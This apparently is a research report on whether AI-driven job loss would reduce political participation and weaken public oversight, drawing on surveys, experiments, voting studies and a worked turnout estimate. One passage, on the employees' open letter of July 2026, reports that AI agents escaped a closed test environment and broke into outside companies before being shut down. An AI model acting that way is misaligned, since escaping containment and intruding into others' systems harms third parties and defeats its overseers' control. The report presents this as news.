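Most Americans expect AI to eliminate far more jobs than it has so far. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of US adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83 per cent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 65 per cent agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. These are predictions about people in general, so they do not show that the respondents themselves felt demoralized.

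Workers were more confident about themselves than about others. Half were very or extremely confident that they could adapt their skills to changes in their current job, and 40 per cent that they would control their career path. Yet 52 per cent of all adults thought that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. This resembles universal helplessness in Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale's theory, in which people become passive but feel little shame.

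The answers about government are more worrying for civic life. Only 11 per cent of workers were highly confident that government agencies would be helpful if AI significantly affected their jobs, and 58 per cent had little or no confidence. Three in five adults agreed that workers must adapt by themselves instead of expecting help from outside. People who believe this have less reason to make demands on politicians. But almost as many, 59 per cent, agreed that the wealth AI generates should be widely shared, which would almost certainly require political action.

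Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, studied what people would lose if they no longer had to work. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported it. Jacobs sorted workers by their main motive:

| Main motive | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic: purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% |
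| Transactional: pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community: belonging and company | 23% |
| Status: recognition and prestige | 17% |

About three-quarters of workers cared most about something other than pay, and the proportions were similar across income levels and between office and manual workers. This supports Jahoda's view that the latent benefits of work matter in all kinds of jobs.

Jacobs also asked people how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their job. A majority said they would leave for their current salary or less. The typical transactional worker wanted 70 per cent of current pay and the typical intrinsic worker 80 per cent. After adjustment for income, occupation and other differences, the average gap between the two groups was only about two percentage points, or five to six when Jacobs allowed for people who refused every offer. One worker in five said they would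 stay even if offered 120 per cent of their pay.

Many respondents would give up part of their income to stop working, which counts against the idea that most people would be lost without a job. However, the survey asked about leaving by choice, which is more like retiring than like learning that a machine has made one's skills worthless. Retiring from a job did little harm to Germans' life satisfaction. People who leave voluntarily can also usually look for another job if they get bored, but full automation would remove that option.

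Workers who valued their job for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar to work if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their job. If they followed through, the people who had lost the most would also be the most likely to strengthen civic life. But they may not, since time diaries from the Great Recession show that Americans spent most of their extra leisure on sleep and television.

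AI could also make work feel less worthwhile before it eliminates any jobs. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for public health campaigns. The slogans were identical, but the researchers randomly attributed them to either AI or a human. The attribution affected how meaningful people found the task and how much effort they were willing to put in. A task of a few minutes is very different from a career, but the result suggests that motivation can change before layoffs happen.

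### Democracy and the belief that AI replaces workers

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) is the most direct study of the link between AI and political withdrawal. The researchers first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, such as debates about how it should develop. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to technology, political views and social background.

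The survey cannot show which came first, because someone who already distrusts the government may expect it to handle AI badly and so predict more job losses. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on nationally representative samples, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. They showed some participants a future in which AI replaces human labour and others a future in which it creates new jobs. In both countries, those who saw the replacement scenario reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI.

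The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. If each experiment split its participants equally between the two scenarios, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations would have been statistically significant. A shift that small would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The results are therefore good evidence that the belief affects political attitudes, but their significance alone does not show that the effect is large.

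The experiments also compared a bleak future with a hopeful one, so the difference in responses could mean that the bleak scenario discouraged people, that the hopeful one encouraged them, or both. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions just after reading a short text, and nobody checked whether they later voted, contacted an official or went to a meeting. Someone could lose interest in AI policy and still vote in every election, although people would need that interest to oversee AI.

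Nobody in these experiments lost a job, and according to the University of Vienna's press release, the study did not examine the psychological mechanisms. Participants may have felt hopeless, or they may have calmly concluded that politics cannot do much about AI. If merely expecting job losses makes people disengage from politics, withdrawal could begin while they still have work, earlier than the withdrawal claim implies.

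### An experiment with real petitions

Raff, a co-author, warns in the same press release that public debate focused on job losses could have side effects for democracy. A larger experiment by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, casts doubt on this. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, or to read nothing. They then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign one of three Change.org petitions.

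Of those who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these shares.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear effect |

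The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, increased demand for government action. It did not clearly make people less willing to sign, but the optimistic statement did. Granulo and colleagues found that the more pessimistic message reduced engagement, so the two studies suggest opposite effects.

One possible reason is that the pessimistic politician also promised policies to protect workers from AI. People who hear about a threat together with a remedy may respond differently from people who hear only that AI will replace them. This would fit the result of Aytaç, Rau and Stokes's experiment on blaming politicians for unemployment. But this explanation is a guess, because Battiston and colleagues did not test a pessimistic statement without such a promise.

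Almost 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did so when they received a link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether reading them changed what people did. When they contacted 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

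Battiston and colleagues think their results explain why parties have avoided the subject of AI. Politicians who raise it gain few activists, and nobody yet knows which voters will win or lose from AI. The researchers worry that the parties' silence leaves a public demand unanswered and may eventually discourage people from taking part in politics. People would then be withdrawing because of that silence as well as job losses.

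### What people who expect substitution want

People who expect AI to replace workers still have political preferences. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They asked how profits, prices, product quality, wages, skills and hiring would change when a company adopts AI, then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers.

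The largest group, at 37.5 per cent, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and make products worse and more expensive, while companies profited. Another 33.5 per cent thought AI would mostly make workers better at their jobs, 17 per cent did not know what to expect, and 12 per cent thought AI would make little difference.

Participants then chose up to three policies from a list of ten. Those who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to choose taxing and regulating AI than those who thought it would help workers. They were also more likely to want less immigration, although that would not prevent AI from replacing workers. Those who thought AI would help workers preferred education and retraining.

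This is far from fatalism about AI, since people who want a tax on it presumably think a government could do something. But respondents only had to pick policies from a list, which takes little effort. Someone can favour a tax on AI and never do anything to bring it about, just as most of the people who promised to sign a petition never signed it.

The study's respondents also reported how they had voted in the 2020 American election or the 2021 Canadian one. Those who expected substitution were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada. Both elections took place before ChatGPT existed, so beliefs about it cannot have caused these votes. The pattern suggests that parties on the left or the right could recruit people who fear substitution, depending on the country.

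The people who did not know what to expect may be a greater concern for oversight than those who feared the worst, because uncertainty can keep people out of a debate even when they are not demoralized. Those who were unsure tended to be older women with little education and low incomes. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, too, the fall in willingness to sign petitions came from people without clear prior views about AI.

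### Protest and bargaining in 2026

Visible opposition to AI grew during 2026. In *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, Garekar (2026) described signs against data centres in the suburbs of Philadelphia and elsewhere. The environmental activist Erin Brockovich had collected nearly 4,000 complaints about data centres from across the country. In a February survey by the University of Pennsylvania, nearly two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

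Only some of this mobilization is about jobs. Residents complain that data centres are noisy, strain water supplies and raise electricity bills, and they would have the same complaints if AI had not displaced anyone. Opponents of a data centre also have a building to fight and a local council to lobby. Job losses from AI are spread across the country, as Garekar notes, unlike the factory closures that once devastated whole towns. A copywriter in Denver and a bookkeeper in Tampa who both lose work to AI, for example, have no common employer to picket.

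Politicians have begun to compete for these voters. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies to give the public a share in their wealth, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Unemployed people may therefore hear that job losses are a political choice, a message that was missing during the spread of industrial robots. Researchers would need the voting records of people in exposed occupations to tell whether such messages worked, because total turnout in the November 2026 midterm elections depends on many other things.

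Unions have already won some control over how employers use AI. Members of the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026 after the tools produced reports full of errors. The Communications Workers of America won rules that make automated surveillance at work more transparent. National Nurses United, which has more than 225,000 members, demands that hospitals get union approval before introducing any technology that affects patient care.

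Most of the people behind these efforts still have jobs, which fits Kurer's finding that workers who fear losing their position react politically before they lose it. They also have bargaining power that displaced workers lack, because hospitals cannot yet run without nurses. A newsroom contract would no longer protect journalists if the company stopped employing them altogether.

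## What lower participation does to oversight

Studies of job loss usually measure its effect on participation, such as turnout or membership, but not on oversight. The withdrawal claim also requires showing that lower participation weakens oversight, since oversight may survive with fewer voters and smaller associations. How much oversight capacity falls depends on who stops taking part and what they contributed.

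### Voters, organized groups and insiders

Voters can remove a government, but they mostly react to what others have found out. Few people read procurement contracts or test the software that assesses benefit claims.

Unions and associations notice many of the problems that officials later investigate. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that members of the US Congress rarely patrol the agencies they supervise. Instead, they wait for complaints from citizens and organized groups, which McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire alarms", and then investigate. This saves effort, but it fails if the people who are harmed don't complain. Unions can also stop work. American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, because the studios needed scripts.

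People who work inside an institution often learn of a problem first, and they can refuse to take part, report it or resign. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed more of them than either auditors or the financial regulator.

Job loss affects these people differently, and only some of the damage depends on how they feel about it:

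| Who does the overseeing | If they lose their jobs but stay hopeful | If they also withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | They keep their votes | Turnout falls, and parties may cater to those who still vote |
| Unions | They lose members and the power to strike | The remaining organizers leave too |
| Other associations | They may gain volunteers with free time | They lose members and raise fewer alarms |
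| Insiders | They lose access and the power to refuse | They also stop speaking out as former employees |

### Who votes and what governments do

Compulsory voting shows what happens when people who don't usually vote start voting. In *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, Fowler (2013) estimated its effects by comparing Australian states that introduced it at different times. Before its introduction, wealthy Australians voted much more than working-class ones. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. Fowler also compared Australia with other rich countries and found that compulsory voting increased spending on pensions.

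Studies of two other countries support the same conclusion. *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* (Bechtel et al., 2016) found that enforced compulsory voting in Switzerland increased support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points. In Brazil, many less educated people had cast invalid votes until electronic voting machines made voting easier. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) found that the machines in effect gave these people the vote, and that governments then spent more on health care, which particularly benefits the poor.

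Austria is the main counterexample. Its nine states introduced and repealed compulsory voting at different times. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) studied elections there from 1949 to 2010. Compulsory voting raised turnout from roughly 80 to 90 per cent, although the authorities almost never enforced the fines for not voting. It had no detectable effect on how much state governments spent, what they spent it on or which parties won. The extra voters seem to have been mostly people with little interest in politics and no party attachment, so parties had little reason to change their policies for them.

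Hoffman and colleagues conclude that turnout changes policy when the people who start or stop voting want something different from everyone else. Workers displaced by AI probably would want different policies, since they would depend on benefits and might want to tax the companies that replaced them. That would make them more like working-class Australians than like the indifferent Austrians. But the first of them to stop voting may be those who already cared least about politics, and their absence would change policy less.

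The Australian figures suggest that each percentage point of turnout added 0.3 to 0.4 points to Labor's vote share. If withdrawal lowered national turnout by 1.5 points, displaced workers' preferred party might lose about half a point, a loss that would matter only in a close election.

These studies measured spending and election results rather than oversight. A government that cuts pensions may still face a hostile press and strict auditors. None of the studies tested whether officials hid more or made more mistakes when fewer people voted.

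### Influence that depends on having the job

In July 2026, employees of AI companies showed how much influence a small number of insiders can have. They published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. All 1,134 initial signatories worked at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the number soon passed 1,200.

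A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of them, Hugging Face, had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. However, only OpenAI could shut down the model responsible, which it did.

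The 1,134 signatories are a tiny share of any electorate, but they drew attention because they knew the systems and their employers needed them. A similar statement from the same number of laid-off copywriters would probably have received little coverage.

The statement is weaker evidence of employees putting pressure on their employers. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the next day, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's chief executive had signed it and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have disliked publicity, but others may have worried about their careers, since the jobs that give people influence also give them a reason to be careful with it.

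Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to work together to slow development. They described such coordinated efforts as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

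AI could remove this kind of influence without demoralizing anyone. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and Anthropic had reported in June that its models wrote most of the code added to its codebase. Researchers who lose their jobs can no longer see what a company is building or refuse to build it, however determined they are. Psychological withdrawal matters more among those who keep their jobs. An engineer who thinks nothing can change the outcome may stop reporting problems, which turnout figures would not measure.

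### Skills that fade without practice

People who stop using their influence could lose it if they forget how to exercise it. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of trained skills and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. Most of the skills were specific tasks that people had learned for a study or a training course, so skills practiced over a career probably last longer.

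Evidence on unemployed people is less alarming. Per-Anders Edin and Magnus Gustavsson (2008) used repeated literacy tests in Sweden and found that a full year out of work was associated with a fall of about 5 places in a ranking of 100 people. More recent German research by Jonathan Cohen, Andrew Johnston and Attila Lindner found little sign that general skills decline during unemployment. People can probably still read a budget or follow an argument after years without a job, but auditing a hospital or inspecting an AI system takes more specialized skills that go out of date.

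Institutions can lose skills as well. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo argues that governments will keep moving analysts from long-term work to the latest crisis, until rebuilding the lost expertise costs more than relying on AI. In his simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These numbers come from the assumptions in his equations, not from measurements of real institutions.

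A state could preserve such skills by paying people to practise them, as armies do with reservists. Sahoo similarly proposes protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring humans to deliberate on the most important decisions. This would work even if most people had no job, but someone has to demand it before the last experienced staff retire.

### Governments that do not need their taxpayers

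Some governments already rely on money that most of their citizens did not earn, because much of their income comes from oil or another resource instead of from taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states, a term that the economist Hossein Mahdavy applied to Iran in 1970. People who write about AI draw this comparison because a government could similarly rely on revenue from a few highly automated companies.

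Michael Ross tested the idea in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. He suggested that citizens who pay little tax may demand less in return. The government may also use oil money to buy support through public spending, keep independent groups from forming, or fund a larger security force.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Oil states differ from others in many ways, and some were autocracies before anyone found oil. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that this finding might be right for the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profits. They argued that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely once governments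 took control of it.

Even if Ross is right, the evidence mostly concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic. It is less useful for predicting whether an established democracy would decline if it stopped needing its workers, and Norway has remained democratic despite having a great deal of oil. Many oil states also give their citizens government jobs, so they don't show how people behave when they have an income but no work.

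An experiment by Laura Paler in Indonesia, published in 2013, is closer to the withdrawal claim because it tested what citizens do. She ran an information campaign that led some people to think of local government revenue as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes did more to monitor the budget and were more willing to act against the incumbent. But people in the windfall group also turned against the incumbent when they learned how the government spent the money. If this applies to a country funded by AI revenue, citizens might watch the government less even without being demoralized, and publishing clear accounts might reverse part of that decline.

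### Whether a few active people are enough

Most oversight has always come from a minority. Courts, auditors and journalists do much of it for a living, and a few campaigners do much of the rest. If they carry on, it may not matter much that discouraged people who have lost their jobs stop going to meetings. The July statement supports this view. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask in which the signatories made up only about 4 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, though they included many of the most senior researchers.

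But a minority can usually only draw attention to a problem, and then needs others to act on it. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan showed this in a 2008 study of Brazil, where the federal government chose towns by lottery and audited their spending. Corrupt mayors were less likely to win re-election if the auditors published their findings before the vote, especially in towns with a local radio station. Because it was voters who removed the mayors, the same reports would have achieved less if most of those voters had given up on politics.

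Auditing and journalism are also jobs that AI could take over. An active minority may have different interests from the people who have dropped out. AI researchers, for example, worry about losing control of AI systems and may pay less attention to how a benefits office treats a former warehouse worker.

### Votes without jobs

People who lose their jobs keep their votes, and groups without jobs have used theirs to gain political influence. Most American women had no paid work when they won the vote, but research by Grant Miller, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, shows that governments then spent more on health. Pensioners vote more than young people in most rich countries, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions.

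The examples of pensioners and of the women who won the vote are good evidence against the claim that job loss automatically makes people powerless. They are less reassuring about a world without work. Pensioners usually formed their voting habits while they were working, and the panel studies suggest that unemployment mainly harms the habits of the young. When the women won the vote, the state still needed their families as workers and soldiers.

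In Sahoo's scenario, representatives would approve whatever AI systems recommend, so voters could replace the representatives without changing the recommendations. If that happened, high turnout would not protect oversight, but withdrawal would not be the cause of the problem either.

### Power in the hands of a few people

Tom Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power by this route. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages. He also finds it hard to see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose control as long as their AI systems were aligned with their wishes, because those systems could warn them of the danger and there are few enough leaders to reach an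 agreement.

Davidson therefore thinks that power is more likely to end up with a small group. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He accepts that power could become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it, if the elite let competition push everyone else aside.

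If he is right, the withdrawal claim is wrong about who gains power but may still describe how most people lose it. Having humans in charge does little for people who have no say over their government. Public oversight might even matter more in this case, because a small group of identifiable officeholders can be voted out or prosecuted.

Davidson also argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, when they will understand them better and have AI to help. This assumes somebody is watching and able to respond, which widespread withdrawal would undermine. But he also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, which could make oversight easy enough that even tired, discouraged people would do some of it. Whether this worked would depend on who controlled those AIs.

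### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out how societies resist. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that would slow it down. He considers a smooth loss of power unlikely because people interpret what is happening to them, organize and come into conflict.

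His historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to divide people into a bloc that depends on the AI industry and another that opposes it. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier workers did. He also cites reactance, the urge to push back when one's freedom is threatened, as a source of resistance. Countries with different institutions may take different paths, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

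Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume passivity without explaining it. This criticism applies only partly to the withdrawal claim, which attributes passivity to demoralization. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Unemployed Poles were less willing to protest, but unemployed Norwegians voted slightly more.

Jedlička's own mechanisms have a similar weakness, because he does not specify when anger would outweigh resignation. He acknowledges that the paper is not a predictive model, and he accepts that a government might suppress an uprising and become stronger. The machine breakers are good evidence that people resist, but not that resistance preserves their influence. They did not stop mechanization, even though employers still partly needed the work they were defending.

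### People who take part but rely on AI

Oversight can also weaken even if people stay politically active. A person may vote, comment on planning applications and write to officials, but leave the thinking to a chatbot. Turnout and membership figures would still look good, and the person might feel cheerful.

*Who's in Charge?*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in January 2026, examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. It gives the example of someone who wants to protect a forest and asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, that person has taken part without expressing what they think.

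Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three types appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so they did not seem to be giving up in despair.

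The researchers mostly measured the risk of harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. They found clear signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in only 0.048 per cent of conversations. Relying on a tool also doesn't always reduce a person's influence. A sailor who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars and still get where he wants to go. Oversight depends on the skills people need to notice when the tool is wrong.

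Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, doctors found them in 22 per cent of examinations done without it, down from 28 per cent before. Something else may have changed over the same months, but if the AI caused the drop, these doctors lost some of their ability to check its results while still fully employed.

Withdrawal and over-reliance could also occur in the same person. Sharma and colleagues found the risks were more common among users who were in distress or going through a major upheaval. Losing a job is often such an upheaval, but they did not record whether users had work, so nobody can tell from their data whether unemployed people rely on chatbots more than others do.

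## A worked estimate of how large the effect could be

No published study has estimated how far civic participation would fall if AI replaced most workers. The estimate below is original to this report and combines published figures with some guesses. It covers only voting, because researchers know much more about how job loss affects voting than about how it affects union work or complaints to officials. It is meant to illustrate which assumptions matter most, not to forecast the effect.

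### The direct effect

The simplest version assumes that only displaced people change their behaviour:

change in turnout = share of the electorate displaced × change in voting per displaced person

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the electorate displaced | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Fall in voting per displaced person | 2 points | 5 points | 9 points |
| Fall in national turnout | 0.2 points | 1.5 points | 5.4 points |
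| Approximate share of American jobs lost | One in six | Half | All |
| Displaced people's share of all votes | 9.7% | 28.2% | 56.0% |

The job figures assume that about 59 per cent of adults are employed, as in the United States in November 2026. In the British panel data that Azzollini analysed, unemployment lowered turnout by roughly 2 percentage points on average and roughly 9 at age 20. The high case applies the 9-point drop to everyone, although the same data show little effect after age 35. The middle case uses 5 points, which is a guess between the two.

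Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Unemployed Norwegians were about 2 percentage points more likely to vote, and if 30 per cent of an electorate responded the same way, turnout would rise by about 0.6 percentage points.

The last row of the table assumes that 60 per cent of every group voted before the job losses. In the high case, displaced people would still cast most of the votes, though they might not all want the same thing. Their turnout would have to fall by 20 points, to 40 per cent, before they lost that majority.

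### Compared with ordinary elections

Turnout often changes by more than this between elections. Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2022*, which includes figures up to 2024, reports that turnout in American presidential elections rose from 60.1 per cent in 2016 to 66.6 per cent in 2020, then fell to 63.9 per cent in 2024. The average change between consecutive presidential elections from 2004 to 2024 was about 3 points, twice the fall in the middle case. The Independent's *Turnout at General Election lowest for more than 20 years* reports that British turnout fell from 67.3 per cent in 2019 to 59.9 per cent in 2024, a larger fall than in the high case.

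National turnout would therefore be a poor warning signal. About 49 per cent of eligible Americans voted in the November 2026 midterms, the second-highest midterm turnout in more than a century, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). Nobody could tell from that figure whether AI had already reduced turnout by 0.2 percentage points.

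But ordinary swings tend to reverse and have many causes. A fall of 1.5 points that came from one group and lasted for decades could do more harm than a fall of 7 points that reversed at the next exciting election.

### How much displacement forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to predict labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6 per cent in January 2025. The typical economist expected it to fall to 58.3 per cent by 2050, mostly for reasons such as an ageing population. The typical forecast for 2050 was 55 per cent in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and 59.2 per cent if AI progressed slowly. The difference between the two scenarios is about 4 points, or roughly 10 million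 people.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey closed in February 2026, so that figure does not reflect AI progress since then. Faster progress would not resolve the experts' disagreement, which Karger and colleagues found was mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

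Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from users of a forecasting website. On 5 December 2026, its middle forecast was that the United States would have 2.2 per cent fewer jobs in 2035 than in 2025, with a one-in-four chance of a fall of at least 11.3 per cent. Forecasters expected slightly more jobs in 2035 than in 2025 if AI stopped improving on standard tests. The hub's main page showed a middle forecast of a 4 per cent fall, and the detailed figures lag behind the website.

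The consultancy Forrester is more pessimistic about the near future. Its report *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* predicts 10.4 million lost jobs, compared with 8.7 million in the Great Recession. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

These forecasts use different measures, so the table converts them into shares of the adult population.

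| Forecast | What it predicts | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, middle forecast for 2035 | 2.2% fewer jobs | 1.3% |
| Forrester, 2030 | 6.1% of jobs lost | 3.6% |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress, 2050 | Participation about 4 points lower because of AI | 4% |
| Metaculus, one-in-four chance for 2035 | At least 11.3% fewer jobs | At least 6.7% |
| Amodei, by about 2030 | Unemployment of 10–20% | 6–12% |

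Only the top of Amodei's range reaches the low case of 10 per cent, and his figures include people who would have been unemployed anyway. Even if each displaced person became 9 percentage points less likely to vote, turnout would fall by at most about 1 point under the forecasts in the table.

The economists' combined forecasts gave a 14.3 per cent chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. That would be a drop of at least 17 points from early 2026, and a 17-point drop falls between the low and middle cases. The withdrawal claim is about the high case, which goes far beyond what most forecasters consider likely.

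Many workers can also be displaced without employment falling much. Suppose 3 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI every year and all of them find new ones within months. Employment barely changes, but after ten years up to 30 per cent of workers have been displaced at least once. Some of the younger ones might vote less for years, even after finding new jobs.

### The same exercise with the robot estimate

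The regional evidence leads to a very different estimate. Chugunova and colleagues estimate 13 fewer voters per robot. With about six jobs lost per robot, that is roughly 2.2 fewer voters for every lost job. If the same ratio held for AI, turnout would fall by about 22 percentage points in the low case, 65 in the middle case and 130 in the high case. The last two figures exceed the entire turnout of 2024.

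The ratio cannot hold for large shocks. It comes from places that differed by about half a robot per thousand workers, or about three lost jobs per thousand. The low case involves about 170 lost jobs per thousand, more than fifty times as many.

For small shocks, the two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because panel studies leave out any effect that displaced workers share with everyone else. Suppose a factory closes and turnout falls by 5 points among the 10 per cent of residents who lose their jobs, and by 3 points among everyone else. A panel study would find an effect of 2 points (5 − 3), and the direct calculation would give a fall of 0.2 points across the town (0.1 × 2). The actual fall would be 3.2 points (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3).

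The robot estimate may also overstate the effect of each lost job on turnout. Robots reduced the wages of people who kept their jobs, and some of those people may have stopped voting too. Regional differences also don't always add up to a national effect. If a campaign moves its advertising from a town with many robots to one with few, turnout may fall in the town with many and rise in the other, with little change overall.

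The robot estimate therefore works poorly as a multiplier, but it is useful as a sign that the direct calculation could miss most of the effect if people who keep their jobs also withdraw.

### Why past studies may understate the effect

Nearly everyone in the panel studies could expect to work again. In Chugunova and colleagues' survey experiment, people who read about layoffs caused by machines still thought the workers had options. They were more likely than people who read about foreign competition to recommend retraining for a new occupation (28 per cent against 20 per cent), and less likely to recommend looking for a job straight away (42 per cent against 53 per cent). Retraining would be poor advice if AI could also do the new occupation, and no study has measured how people vote once they have run out of such options.

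The panel studies, which cover unemployment of all kinds, would also capture little of the fatalism that people feel about layoffs caused by machines.

Politicians may also have less reason to help. Chugunova and colleagues cite research by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall showing that members of Congress voted for more protectionist trade bills when Chinese imports hurt their districts. Factory owners wanted that protection as much as their workers did, but owners gain when their firms replace workers with machines. If politicians respond mainly to wealthier constituents, as other research suggests, displaced workers will get less help with automation than they got with trade.

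Unions and parties may also leave affected places, consistent with the losses of union members and working-class candidates that Agnolin found. A worker who lost a job in a typical panel study probably still lived near an active union branch or party office.

The effect on young people could take decades to appear. Suppose half of all young people never find a first job and each remains 9 points less likely to vote for life. When this generation makes up a tenth of the electorate, national turnout is 0.45 points lower. Once it and later generations in the same position make up the whole electorate, turnout is 4.5 points lower. The weakest assumption is that the effect lasts for life, because Azzollini found that it lasted only up to five years, although most people in those data eventually found work. Metaculus forecasters expect 10.5 per cent of new graduates to be unemployed in 2035, which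 is nearly double the 2025 rate but far below the half assumed here.

Children who grow up without seeing adults work might also learn less about politics at home. The evidence on young people's own unemployment does not show whether that would happen.

### Why past studies may overstate it

If joblessness became common, its stigma would probably weaken, but that would be more likely to reduce misery than to raise turnout.

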